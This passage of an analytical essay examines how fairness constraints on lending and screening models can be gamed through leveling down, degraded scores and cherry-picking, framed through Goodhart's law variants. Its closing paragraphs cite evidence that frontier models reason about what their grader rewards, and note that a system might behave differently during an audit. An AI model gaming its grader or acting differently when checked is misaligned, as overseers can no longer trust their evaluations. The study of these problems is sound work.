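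A solver that only sets thresholds cannot do this, and it cannot make its own scores less accurate, which is another way to lower a false positive rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel tried degrading the scores on data from Broward County, Florida, where risk scores for violent reoffending were about equally accurate for Black and white defendants. They grouped low-risk and high-risk Black defendants together and gave everyone in a group its average score. This pulled the scores toward the overall average, so fewer people were above the threshold for detention. When the false positive rates became equal, the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance. This result weakens Hardt and colleagues' argument that equalizing error rates encourages better prediction, at least when the constraint applies only to false positives.

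### Goodhart's law

Specification gaming resembles Goodhart's law, the popular form of which is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four variants, and degenerate solutions fit some of them better than others.

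Regressional Goodhart occurs because anyone who selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. D-hacking fits this variant well because a measured gap is the model's true gap plus sampling error, so the smallest of many measured gaps is probably small partly by luck. *Embedded Agency* suggests that this variant is the easiest to counter, using Bayes' rule. Here that would mean adjusting an unusually small gap toward the model's average.

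In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the proxy into a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Accepting too many people from B is a fairly good example. By Liu and colleagues' figures, a loan raises the expected credit score of someone at 0.9 but lowers that of someone at 0.3, so raising B's acceptance rate helps the group at first but eventually harms it. The fit is imperfect because the harmful rate need not be extreme, since A's acceptance rate was 60 percent from the start.

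Causal Goodhart happens when someone's intervention changes how the proxy and the goal are related. One form is metric manipulation, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything. Leveling down is similar, because the lender closes the gap by lowering A's acceptance rate and does nothing for B. Unlike changing a grade, which leaves the student's knowledge as it was, leveling down also takes loans away from people in A. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the law, in which over-optimizing a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. Leveling down fits the weak version if the goal is only to help B, and the strong version if A's applicants matter too.

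Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant count the "cobra effect" as an example, named for a story about colonial India in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Deliberate fairness hacking also belongs in this category, as does leveling down when a regulator imposes parity on a lender that cares only about its gain. The regulator wants the lender to accept more people from B, but the lender refuses people in A instead because that costs less. The same refusals would be causal Goodhart if the lender had imposed the constraint on itself.

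Cherry-picking under predictive parity fits worst. In the paper's simplest models, someone selects for a high value of the proxy, but predictive parity can require one group's precision to fall. The solver has accurate scores, so it is not selecting for errors either. Cherry-picking works because very different selections of people can have the same precision. Krakovna and colleagues describe this kind of problem better when they warn that a specification can be too broad and therefore easy to satisfy with a "degenerate solution".

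### Why fairness measures may be especially vulnerable

Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, argue that anyone who turns a fairness measure into a constraint assumes an exception to the law. They consider fairness measures particularly sensitive to Goodhart's law because each one matches a fair distribution only under certain moral and factual assumptions. The solver is given only the measure, not these assumptions.

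Suppose a company ranks job applicants with a model trained on employees' appraisals, and biased managers have marked everyone in one group down by about 10 points. Lowering that group's threshold by 10 points would correct the bias. But a solver looks for the thresholds that equalize selection rates with the least loss of accuracy, measured against the biased appraisals. It might lower that group's threshold by only 4 points and raise the other group's by 6. The selection rates would be equal, but the company would turn away good applicants from both groups.

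In another example, a deadly disease is equally common in two groups but often causes no symptoms in one, so doctors detect it less often there. Preventive treatment helps people who would get the disease but has severe side effects for everyone. Demographic parity requires doctors to treat more people in the group with fewer symptoms, although they have no evidence about which of those people would benefit. The two groups may still benefit unequally even though they are treated at the same rate.

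Weerts and colleagues conclude that people should judge fairness by how a decision affects the person who receives it. They add a final stage for these effects to Hertweck and colleagues' account of where inequalities come from. Counting interviews is reasonable because an interview helps any sufficiently qualified applicant, but counting treatments or loans is not, because some of them do harm.

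The paper's examples are deliberately simple, and it does not compare fairness measures with other common targets such as exam results. It therefore makes a stronger case that fairness measures are vulnerable than that they are unusually vulnerable. Another reason to think measures of equality are unusually vulnerable is that a lender can close a gap in accuracy by becoming less accurate about everyone, whereas it cannot raise its overall accuracy that way.

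### Disputed purposes and known costs

A strict egalitarian would say that leveling down is not specification gaming, because equality was the purpose of the constraint. The definition of specification gaming does not settle this, since it takes the intended outcome as given, and Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to separate gaming from welcome but unexpected solutions. The simplest test is to ask the people who want a constraint, before anyone runs the solver, whether they would be satisfied if it refused everyone, and few would say yes. For example, the US government presumably did not want Meta to meet its targets by showing housing ads to fewer people, although the settlement allowed it.

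Another objection is that everyone knows fairness constraints reduce accuracy, so a developer who accepts the loss is making a trade-off, not gaming the constraint. Corbett-Davies, Goel and their co-authors partly support this in the 2023 version of their paper, where they prove that for almost any distributions of risk, the policy with the highest utility violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates. Some loss is therefore nearly inevitable under these constraints and is not in itself a sign of gaming.

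But a trade-off should benefit someone. The same paper considers diabetes screening, which experts recommend for anyone with a risk of at least 1.5 percent. That rule would screen 81 percent of Asian Americans and 69 percent of white Americans. Raising the threshold to 2.2 percent for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1 percent for white Americans would screen 75 percent of each group. Some Asian Americans at relatively high risk would then go untested, and some white Americans at low risk would get a test that doctors would advise against. Both groups would be worse off, and the only gain would be equal screening rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel find that common fairness definitions typically lead to policies that are "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning some other policy would do better on every goal considered.

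If a hospital sees each group's results and approves the model anyway, it has accepted responsibility for the outcome, and it makes little sense to say that the solver gamed the hospital's constraint. The hospital may still be gaming a regulator's constraint if the regulator sees only the gap between groups.

### What changes with a stronger optimizer

Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a worse one would miss. Work on fairness supports this a little, since Mittelstadt and colleagues needed a fairly deep decision tree to be sure that Fairlearn could treat men and women differently.

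As optimizers improve, degenerate solutions that satisfy the fairness constraint but aren't optimal should become rarer, except where someone wants them, while those that are optimal should become more common.

The range of actions available to an optimizer matters as much as its skill. If a solver can only move thresholds, a floor on acceptance rates prevents it from leveling down. But if the lender could also influence who applies, it could meet a 45 percent floor by discouraging 34 of B's applicants at 0.1 from applying. It would then accept 30 of the remaining 66, or 45 percent, without making any more loans. A fix that works for a threshold search may therefore fail for a system that can take other actions.

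The lender's example cannot show how an optimizer behaves when it knows its work is being checked, because a threshold search has no model of its grader. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) states that adversarial Goodhart was not expected in its experiments, because its language models were too weak for adversarial strategies. By contrast, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites evidence that several frontier models, at some stages of training, have reasoned explicitly about what their grader will reward without any special prompting. Comparing each group's acceptance rate before and after the constraint shows what the lender's solver did, but this check is less reliable against a system that can anticipate it and behave differently during the audit.
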